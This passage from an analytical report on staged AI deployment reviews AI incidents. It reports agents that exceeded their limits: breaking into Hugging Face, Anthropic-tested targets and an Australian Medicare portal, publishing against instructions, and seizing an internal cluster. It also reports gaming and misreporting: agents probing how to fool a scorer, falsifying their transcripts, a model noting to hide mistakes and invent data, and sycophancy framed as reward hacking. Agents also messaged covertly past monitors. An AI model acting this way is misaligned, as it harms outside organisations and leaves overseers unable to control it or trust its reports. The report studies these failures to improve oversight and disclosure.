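Many safety controls review one action at a time, so they can approve each step of a change they would reject as a whole. Suppose the complaints company lets its assistant change the form but requires a manager to approve each change. The assistant asks to add a field for the order number, then to make the field required, then to have the page expire sooner for security, giving a sensible reason each time. The manager approves each request without considering their combined effect, and after a month hardly anyone can finish the form before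 it expires.

Long sessions also give a model more chances to go wrong. If one action in 1,000 oversteps a limit, and the actions are independent, a session of 20 actions has a 2% chance of at least one overstep, and a session of 5,000 actions has a 99% chance. A model could therefore look well behaved in short evaluations but overstep in nearly every long session.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. It also added the monitor that reviews whole sessions and made those sessions easier for employees to inspect. Then it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.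 One miss was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out.

OpenAI restored limited access. Several weeks later it reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards and concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. Limited access had let the company find the gaps before widening it. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog TheZvi, was alarmed by the behavior but praised OpenAI for its candor and for taking the model offline. The pause counts in the company's favor, because OpenAI gave up a tool its staff valued and tried to correct the underlying tendency before continuing.

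However, the model had already acted in public against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but competitors had seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same task. The leak did no obvious harm because the model had published a useful training technique, but closing the post would not have contained something dangerous either. The leak also happened in an evaluation, so it does not show that limited deployment catches faults before they reach outsiders. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* says OpenAI disclosed the leak at least 10 weeks after it happened.

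On the same day that OpenAI published this account, its security staff discovered that other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack arose from testing with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before deployment. To measure the models' full ability, it reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure that it had also deliberately left off the new safeguards for long-running models. The company relied on a sandbox to contain the models.

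The sandbox had already failed during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on May 12, and on May 26 one of them reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. On July 4, heavy agent activity crashed the internal service that carried the messages. Security staff closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The people leading the repair did not know what the messages meant, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. By July 8, agents in the new tests had found another way to communicate.

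OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group. A few refused to take part.

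The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until July 19. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI's staff learned that their own models were responsible when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that it already had.

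Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked, although OpenAI had first thought they wanted the answers to the test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete. They had found a way to produce the expected answers anyway, but thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI later said its scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

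The motive affects what developers should fix. If the agents had wanted answers, OpenAI could have hidden the answers better. Agents that want to fool a scorer have a reason to falsify the records it reads. At least 20% of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained actions the agents had successfully disguised, though only on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people, but falsified transcripts would also mislead people who rely on them.

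These findings come from a narrow investigation. The three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at events from July 7 to 13, and had to let the company remove non-public information. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Their remit did not cover the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, in which agents had gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters by July 19.

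Some of the damage was reversible. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, and OpenAI reported the software flaws to the vendor. But the agents had seen some private data and copied private test material to a public page, which nobody can reliably undo. OpenAI deactivated the research model that led the attack, delayed some training and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to tests like this one. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

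OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but the test favors them because the company had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring. OpenAI also found that the standing instructions and software used in ChatGPT can make this kind of behavior over 100 times rarer, so customers faced much less risk than the raw model's behavior suggests. The greatest danger came from the test that OpenAI used to decide whether later steps would be safe.

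### Breaches in other companies' tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organizations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic began looking on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had found the three incidents by July 24. Neither of the two organizations it reached had noticed the break-ins.

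Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided it. The models mistook real companies for parts of the exercise and attacked them with basic techniques.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and carried on. Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public software repository, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had noted in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped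 on its own once it concluded that the company was real.

Two of the models did harm partly because they mistook real systems for a test. The usual worry is the reverse, that models will recognize tests. Teaching models to tell tests from real systems would help prevent such accidents, but it would also make alignment tests less reliable.

Anthropic thinks the incidents were more an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but cautioned that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison. It promised to monitor its tests more continuously and to check the firms that help run them more strictly. Replacing the stolen credentials cannot undo Opus 4.7's access to a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data.

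OpenAI reported problems in tests run by outside organizations too. In one case, Irregular's test environment was again connected to the internet by mistake. In another, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that the test would resemble a real attack. A sealed environment protects outsiders but gives less realistic results, so better security will not remove the problem entirely.

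Less is known about the other developers. BZH Life, a Ukrainian news site, reported that Google's Gemini gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. The site called this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest cases were in April. The article did not cover when Google noticed, what harm followed or what Google changed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* listed Meta among the companies that reported similar incidents months late, but left unclear whether Meta's models had breached anyone's systems.

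### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while doing an ordinary research task. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI had given the agent web access and asked it to research public spending on medicine. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), the agent tried to get data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the refusals.

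The OpenAI agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor," according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed at the time. OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of past test and training runs, which it started after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents released in November, shows that the company had recorded the incident by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing an address where the public reports security problems. Officials read the email the next day, confirmed the flaw on September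 15 and took the portal offline that evening.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and had learned that it should inform people even when its information is incomplete. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he agreed the breach might never have become known without the email. The government set up a taskforce, planned to move the data to a better-protected site, and began considering a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

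This case is a better guide than the larger attack to what future customers might experience, because nobody had asked the agent to break into anything, and many people will ask an AI system to look up government statistics. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of a public model, so a customer's agent might have stopped at the first refusal. But a test on an ordinary subject can evidently need as much monitoring as a test of hacking.

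### Risks inside the company

Employees may work with versions of a model that lack the public version's protections. *Transformer* describes how a malicious employee could use such a version to attack others, or have a model send its own weights to a foreign government. Outsiders who got into the company's network could do the same.

An internal model can also do harm without being released, because developers increasingly use models to build and monitor their successors. A model could change a few numbers in an experiment or hide an inconvenient result. Researchers would have trouble noticing, since they ran the experiment because they did not know the answer. If a model writes the program that grades safety tests, and the program wrongly passes some failures, the next model goes into use with those failures recorded as passes. By the time anyone finds the mistake, that model may have helped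 to build another.

Internal use still has advantages for gradual deployment. The users are few, the company can watch them closely, and it can withdraw a model without disappointing customers. But outsiders can seldom check whether the company does either. In July 2026, California had the only state law in force that covered internal use. Transformer reported that the law requires the largest developers to submit regular risk reports, but they can file them privately and the reports need not meet any minimum standard.

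### Whether the warnings came in time

So far, the events of 2026 fit Boaz Barak's expectation that smaller failures would come long before a catastrophic one. The failures were survivable, and one of them exposed others. Without the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have searched its records in July, and OpenAI might not have found the Medicare breach in August.

| Case | Stage | Time before the developer noticed | Harm that could not be undone |
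|---|---|---|---|
| Public post by the long-running model | Testing | Short, since OpenAI closed the post quickly | Others had copied the method |
| Hugging Face | Testing, after warning signs in training | Eight days after the break-in | Exposure of private data |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Testing | Up to about three months | Exposure of company data, and harmful code run on 15 systems |
| Google's three breaches | Testing | Not reported | Not reported |
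| Medicare portal | Testing, with web access | Up to 54 days | Exposure of non-public files |

But the failures harmed people outside the companies before the first planned step of deployment. Neither Hugging Face's staff nor the Australian government had agreed to take part in a trial. The Anthropic and Medicare cases did not meet the second of the safeguard's five conditions, because nobody was watching closely enough to notice the failures when they happened.

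The failures also stayed tolerable for reasons that had little to do with gradual deployment. The agents were trying to satisfy a scorer, and lasting damage would not have particularly helped them do that. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on July 12, after many agents' runs had ended, including those of every coordinator the investigators identified. The investigators could not establish why the runs ended, but according to Fortune (2026), they thought OpenAI had probably shut down those evaluations without realizing what the agents were doing. Developers cannot count on a coincidental shutdown to limit future failures.

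The takeover of OpenAI's research cluster partly resembles the failed data-center takeovers that Daniel Kokotajlo thought would give people several chances to learn. But it happened once, on a smaller scale, and OpenAI caught the agents after they had gained control. One of the three investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get."

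### A record that could settle the question

Most known cases are ones that companies chose to publish or that someone else exposed. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI knew about this but did not disclose it until Reuters reported it in September, and explained that it had not considered the episode a security incident. Later that month, the company introduced a framework for publishing some cases within six or 12 business days, and released six cases. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, the company warned that these were not a complete account and did not show how often such behavior occurs. A longer list next year could reflect either worse model behavior or more disclosure by OpenAI.

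Existing rules fill only part of the gap. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These reports go to the authorities, not the public, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

A better record would include near misses, such as the command that timed out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts events that could have caused harm as incidents, along with those that did. For each event, developers should record the stage at which it happened, any earlier warning signs, how long it took to notice, who noticed first, and whether a safeguard, the victim or chance stopped it. They should also record whether the same kind of failure returned in later models.

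The record should include the number of runs as well as the number of failures. Anthropic's six bad runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. But the total counts all runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and if only a small fraction had an open connection, the rate among that fraction would be much higher. OpenAI provided a more useful figure for one of its six cases. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that in about 2% of its internal summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol had written notes telling itself to hide mistakes and invent missing data, and that GPT-6 Astra did so much less often.

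Developers could also estimate how many failures they have missed by having two teams search the same runs separately. Suppose one team finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all failures, there were 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 in total. Together the teams found 46 distinct failures, so about four remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same well-hidden failures, so they should use different methods.

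OpenAI already has much of the material. Information Age reported that by October the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data for past misbehavior, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. An independent team would need access to the same data, but Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not released logs the office had requested.

The case for learning step by step would be much stronger if such a record showed that serious failures usually followed milder ones of the same kind, that developers noticed failures sooner each year, and that repairs held in later models. The critics' case would be stronger if serious failures occurred without milder ones first, if victims kept finding failures before developers did, or if developers kept seeing early signs and continuing anyway, as OpenAI did between May and July.

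## Release to millions of users at once

When a company replaces the model behind a popular service, hundreds of millions of people can get the new version, along with any fault in it, within two days. The developer may notice only a slight change of tone when comparing the new version with the old one. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, this way in April 2025 and withdrew it within a week.

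### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who judge their answers instead of improving those answers, which makes sycophancy a form of reward hacking. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

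OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle change. Its engineers usually test many small training adjustments separately, then combine them. This time the adjustments concerned user feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People may like a flattering answer when they read it but regret following it a month later.

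The combined model did well in most of OpenAI's checks. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, though none of those required for a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, while the rest kept the old one. Some of the expert testers, who talk with each new model before launch, said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the testers' unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

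A larger A/B test would probably have missed the fault too. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. The trial therefore largely measured the same kind of approval the model had been trained on. A model trained to win approval will do well on such a test however many people take part.

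OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday, Sam Altman said that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

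The rollback restored the earlier version of the model, but it could not undo what people had done on the withdrawn version's advice. Someone who had quit a job because ChatGPT praised the idea would still be out of work.

### What OpenAI changed afterward

OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch." It promised to let behavior problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

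According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI also changed its training by grading answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the grades as a reward. On a fixed test, where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

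The fixed test alone would be weak evidence, because a model trained on sycophancy grades can learn kinds of flattery that the grader misses. The results from real use are more convincing, though they were preliminary. They also came from a random sample of single responses, which could miss a model that grows more agreeable over a long conversation.

OpenAI withdrew the update in five days but took longer to address related problems. At the time, its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Almost six months later, after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI published tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced these tests, also describes a later update, of October 3, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. That update reduced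 substandard responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

### How much a 1% release helps

Software companies often limit the damage from a bad update with a percentage rollout, in which a small share of users gets the new version first. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls this first group the canary, after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. If a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 1%. The harm is proportional to the share of traffic exposed, provided that engineers find the fault and withdraw the version as quickly as they would after a full release.

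One can estimate how many people a fault in an AI model will affect by multiplying the number of users, the share who get the new version, and each person's chance of meeting the fault before rollback. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives an example of a failure rate. Using a method it calls experimental, OpenAI estimated before release that about 0.056% of the model's replies might violate its harassment policy, not counting the effect of the other safeguards around the model.

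That rate is per reply, so a user's risk grows with the number of replies they receive. Suppose each user receives 20 replies before the rollback and each reply carries the same independent risk. A user's chance of getting at least one bad reply is then 1 − (1 − 0.00056)^20, or about 1.1%. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in March 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026.

| Weekly users | Share who get the new version | People exposed | People who get at least one bad reply |
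|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 1% | 5 million | 56,000 |
| 500 million | All | 500 million | 5.6 million |
| 1.2 billion | 1% | 12 million | 134,000 |
| 1.2 billion | All | 1.2 billion | 13.4 million |

These figures show how exposure grows, but they are not estimates of the harm from the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI did not publish the update's rate of sycophancy. They are probably too high even for harassment, because bad replies are likely to cluster among people who ask for them. A 1% release also reaches more people as a service grows. To expose only 5 million people in September 2026, OpenAI would have had to start with about 0.4% of its users.

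A small release can do less harm even if the fault takes longer to find. If a developer needs five days to find a fault and withdraw a version that reaches everyone, a 1% release would take 500 days to do as much harm. But if nobody notices the fault during the small release, the company widens access and everyone gets the faulty version a little later. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was a small trial of this kind, and its good results encouraged OpenAI to release the update.

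Percentage rollouts work best against harms that add up one person at a time, such as bad advice or deleted files. They help much less when a single failure can cause severe harm. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a random 12 million users may well include a person who wants one, so the developer has to choose its first users by who they are. A rollout to a small share of users can also miss harms that depend on many people getting the same answer. If a model recommends selling a particular stock, sales by 1% of its users may not move the price, but sales by all its users could start a panic.

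### When every copy makes the same mistake

Copies of a model share the same parameters, so a situation that makes one fail will tend to make the others fail too. This is called correlated failure. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI assistants to handle complaints, and each assistant has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any given week. If the faults are unrelated, about ten companies have trouble in a typical week. If the faults all come from one model that every company uses, all 1,000 companies have trouble at once in an average of one week in 100, and none do in the other weeks. The average is ten companies a week in both cases, but in the second case customers have no unaffected company to turn to when a fault occurs.

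Correlated failure can also make a fault harder to see. If one company's assistant makes the complaint form harder to complete, a regulator may wonder why complaints fell only at that company. If a shared model does this at every company, complaints fall across the industry and service seems to have improved. A developer that gives everyone a new version at once loses its comparison group in the same way. Google considers it risky to judge a change by comparing the service before and after, since other things may have changed too.

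There is little public evidence on how faults spread through products built on one AI model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the closest case. In August 2025, Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents, which made the answers worse. In the worst hour, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Amazon's platform, which other companies use to build products with Claude, it never affected more than 0.18%, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004%. The fault reached other companies' products at very different rates because it lay in how each platform ran the model, whereas a flaw in the model's parameters would have been present on every platform.

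Successive models can share a fault too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to the training for a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of goblins rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. The habit then spread to other personalities through a feedback loop in training, and GPT-5.5 also had it.

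The goblin habit was harmless, but it shows a weakness in rollback. A developer that withdraws its newest model usually falls back on the previous one, which may have the same fault in a milder form. No drop in evaluation scores had alerted OpenAI to the habit. A more harmful habit could spread from model to model in the same way if it were as subtle at first.

### Why developers cannot recall published weights

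A developer can recall a model only if it controls every copy. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because ChatGPT's users all reached the model through OpenAI's servers. Once staff restored the older version on those servers, users' next messages went to it automatically.

The developer of a downloadable model can publish a corrected version, but the correction helps only the people who install it. If 100,000 people download a dangerous model and 99% delete it when the developer asks, 1,000 people still have copies, and any of them can put the model back online.

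Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, point out that a developer cannot decommission a model after a leak, because it no longer controls the model or its use. One measure they describe is to offer the model through an API first, and to publish the weights only when the developer is confident that the model poses minimal risk to society. The developer can expand API access as gradually as it likes, but publishing the weights is a single step that nobody can reverse.

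One advantage of downloadable models over hosted ones is that their developers can't change them overnight. ChatGPT's users all received the sycophantic version within about a day, without choosing it. A bad version of a downloadable model is permanent once its weights are published, but it can spread more slowly because owners install updates at different times and the first to install it can warn the others.

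### Whether mass use finds faults fastest

Supporters of wide release can answer that millions of users will find a fault faster than any test, and that a company can withdraw a hosted model within days. OpenAI made a limited version of this argument after the rollback, saying that real use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, but that for known severe risks it relies on extensive testing before launch.

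The GPT-4o case partly supports this reply. OpenAI knew it had a problem three days after the rollout began and had removed the faulty version two days later. But some testers had sensed a problem before anyone outside the company got the model. The wide release produced enough complaints to outweigh the favorable numbers. OpenAI could have learned the same thing while exposing far fewer people if it had taken the testers' unease seriously and asked its trial users about flattery.

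Sycophancy was also unusually easy to see, because users could read the flattery for themselves. Anthropic took longer to fix several faults that showed themselves less clearly:

| Fault | Began | Withdrawn or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | April 29, 2025 | 5 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 to 18, 2025, as the fix reached each platform | 30 to 44 days |
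| Stray characters and errors in Claude's answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2, 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude Code set to reason less by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 days |
| Claude Code caching bug | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 days |
| Instruction that made Claude Code too brief | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 days |

The server error began as an accidental small release, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. On August 29, a routine server change began to increase the number of affected requests. Complaints jumped, but staff did not immediately connect them to the change. Anthropic had tested its changes on small groups first, but its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules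 also limited which conversations engineers could read.

Wider exposure did make the fault easier to notice, as supporters of wide release would expect, but Anthropic had no known group of affected users to compare with everyone else. In Google's example, the canary's errors barely show in the figures for the whole service but become obvious when engineers look at the two versions separately. A deliberate 1% release can make a fault visible without exposing everyone, if the developer measures the right thing.

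The 2026 faults were harder to diagnose because they overlapped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that three unrelated changes affected different users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms. Anthropic said that neither its employees' own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Internal tests of the first change had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

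All these faults were fairly mild, and a company would probably act faster if its model were doing obvious damage. But perverse behavior can make a service look better, as with the complaint form, and then the company wouldn't see a falling score or many complaints that would prompt it to act.

Companies could help settle how well small releases work by publishing a timeline for each major update. It should include the share of users with the new version on each date, what the company measured, when the first complaint and internal alert came, and when the last user got the old version back. OpenAI gave most of the dates for the GPT-4o update but not the size or length of the A/B test.

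The timelines should also cover updates that a company stopped during a small trial, because outsiders mostly hear about the faults that got through. It would be strong evidence for percentage rollouts if small trials had stopped nine faults for every one they missed. If the trials had missed most of the faults that users later found, developers would need better measurements more than smaller releases. OpenAI could begin by running the withdrawn version of GPT-4o through its current release process, without telling the reviewers which model it is, and publishing whether the reviewers would have stopped it.

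## Harms that appear only after wide use

Users noticed the flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update within days. Other harms are less obvious, and the people affected are unlikely to report them. A person may grow lonelier over months of talking to a chatbot, or a doctor who relies on AI may slowly lose the habit of looking closely.

The simplest reason a staged release misses such harms is that they can take longer to develop than each stage lasts. Adding users helps a developer find rare failures, but a two-week trial will miss a harm that takes six months to develop, even with ten million users, because none of them will have used the system for that long.

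The developer also needs to know what would have happened without the system. Loneliness and depression were common long before chatbots, so extra cases are hard to pick out. Suppose 1% of people develop some problem in an ordinary year, and a chatbot raises that to 1.1%. Researchers would have to follow about 163,000 people with the chatbot and as many without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Among a billion users, the same difference would mean a million extra cases. A/B tests compare a new version with an old one, so they miss any harm that both versions cause.

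Some harms also don't appear in any individual conversation. Someone might ask a chatbot for advice each evening instead of phoning her sister. A reviewer could read 200 of these conversations and find every reply sensible, because the harm is that the user talks to her sister less.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

OpenAI did not study users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until the fall of 2024, when the product was almost two years old. One of the researchers described the work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find," according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

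The main evidence came from a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (running on GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

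People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and more compulsive in their use, and they spent less time with other people. People used it for about five minutes a day on average, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28.

This does not show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, because people chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that can't account for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more, even if the chatbot did no harm.

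The trial also could not show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because every participant used one. Across all conditions, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but either change could have come from holidays or the time of year.

The random assignment does support comparisons between the conditions. At the same amount of daily use, people assigned to the engaging voice scored about 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of dependence. The advantages of voice shrank or disappeared with longer daily use. But the engaging voice also led people to talk for longer, about six minutes a day compared with just over four for text. Adjusting for time spent therefore removes part of the voice's effect, so even this comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment would normally provide.

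*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, notes that the researchers also first measured dependence at the end of the first week. They would have missed any attachment that formed in the first few days. Fang and colleagues caution that four weeks may be too short to capture long-term effects, and the wait that Anthropic has adopted for its own frontier models is half as long.

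### Users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* what shares of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of serious distress or attachment in their conversations. Sam Altman had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, as Raicu noted in *About chatbot psychosis*. By September 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users.

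| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, if the share held at 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The last column is only illustrative, since OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed, and that later measurements might not be comparable.

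Cases this rare are hard to detect. If the detector wrongly flagged three healthy users in every 10,000, those false alarms would make up almost half of the 0.07% in the first row. OpenAI accepted some false alarms to find more of the real cases.

Even accurate figures would not measure ChatGPT's effect on these people. Someone may become suicidal for unrelated reasons and then confide in ChatGPT, and the conversation may help, make things worse or change nothing. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know how the same people, or similar ones, fared without the chatbot. The attachment figure comes closest to measuring an effect, because nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it, but it doesn't show how many of these people would otherwise have had closer friendships.

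Clinicians compared OpenAI's updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses, depending on the subject, though they agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's new tests for emotional reliance and psychiatric emergencies can detect a model that encourages a delusion, but a model could pass all of them while its users slowly withdrew from other people.

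### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

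Before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

No clinic in the study went without AI throughout, so other changes could have caused the drop. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program. The clinics filled the free places from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier doctors or different patients could account for some of the drop, although it remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

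Examinations done with AI during the same three months had a detection rate of 25.3%, which was higher than the 22.4% without AI but lower than the original 28.4%. A clinic that compared only its AI days with its other days would have concluded that the tool helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have overstated the benefit of these tools in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group were using AI on other days. A developer that runs a staged release could make the same mistake if using the system changes how its trial users work when it is off.

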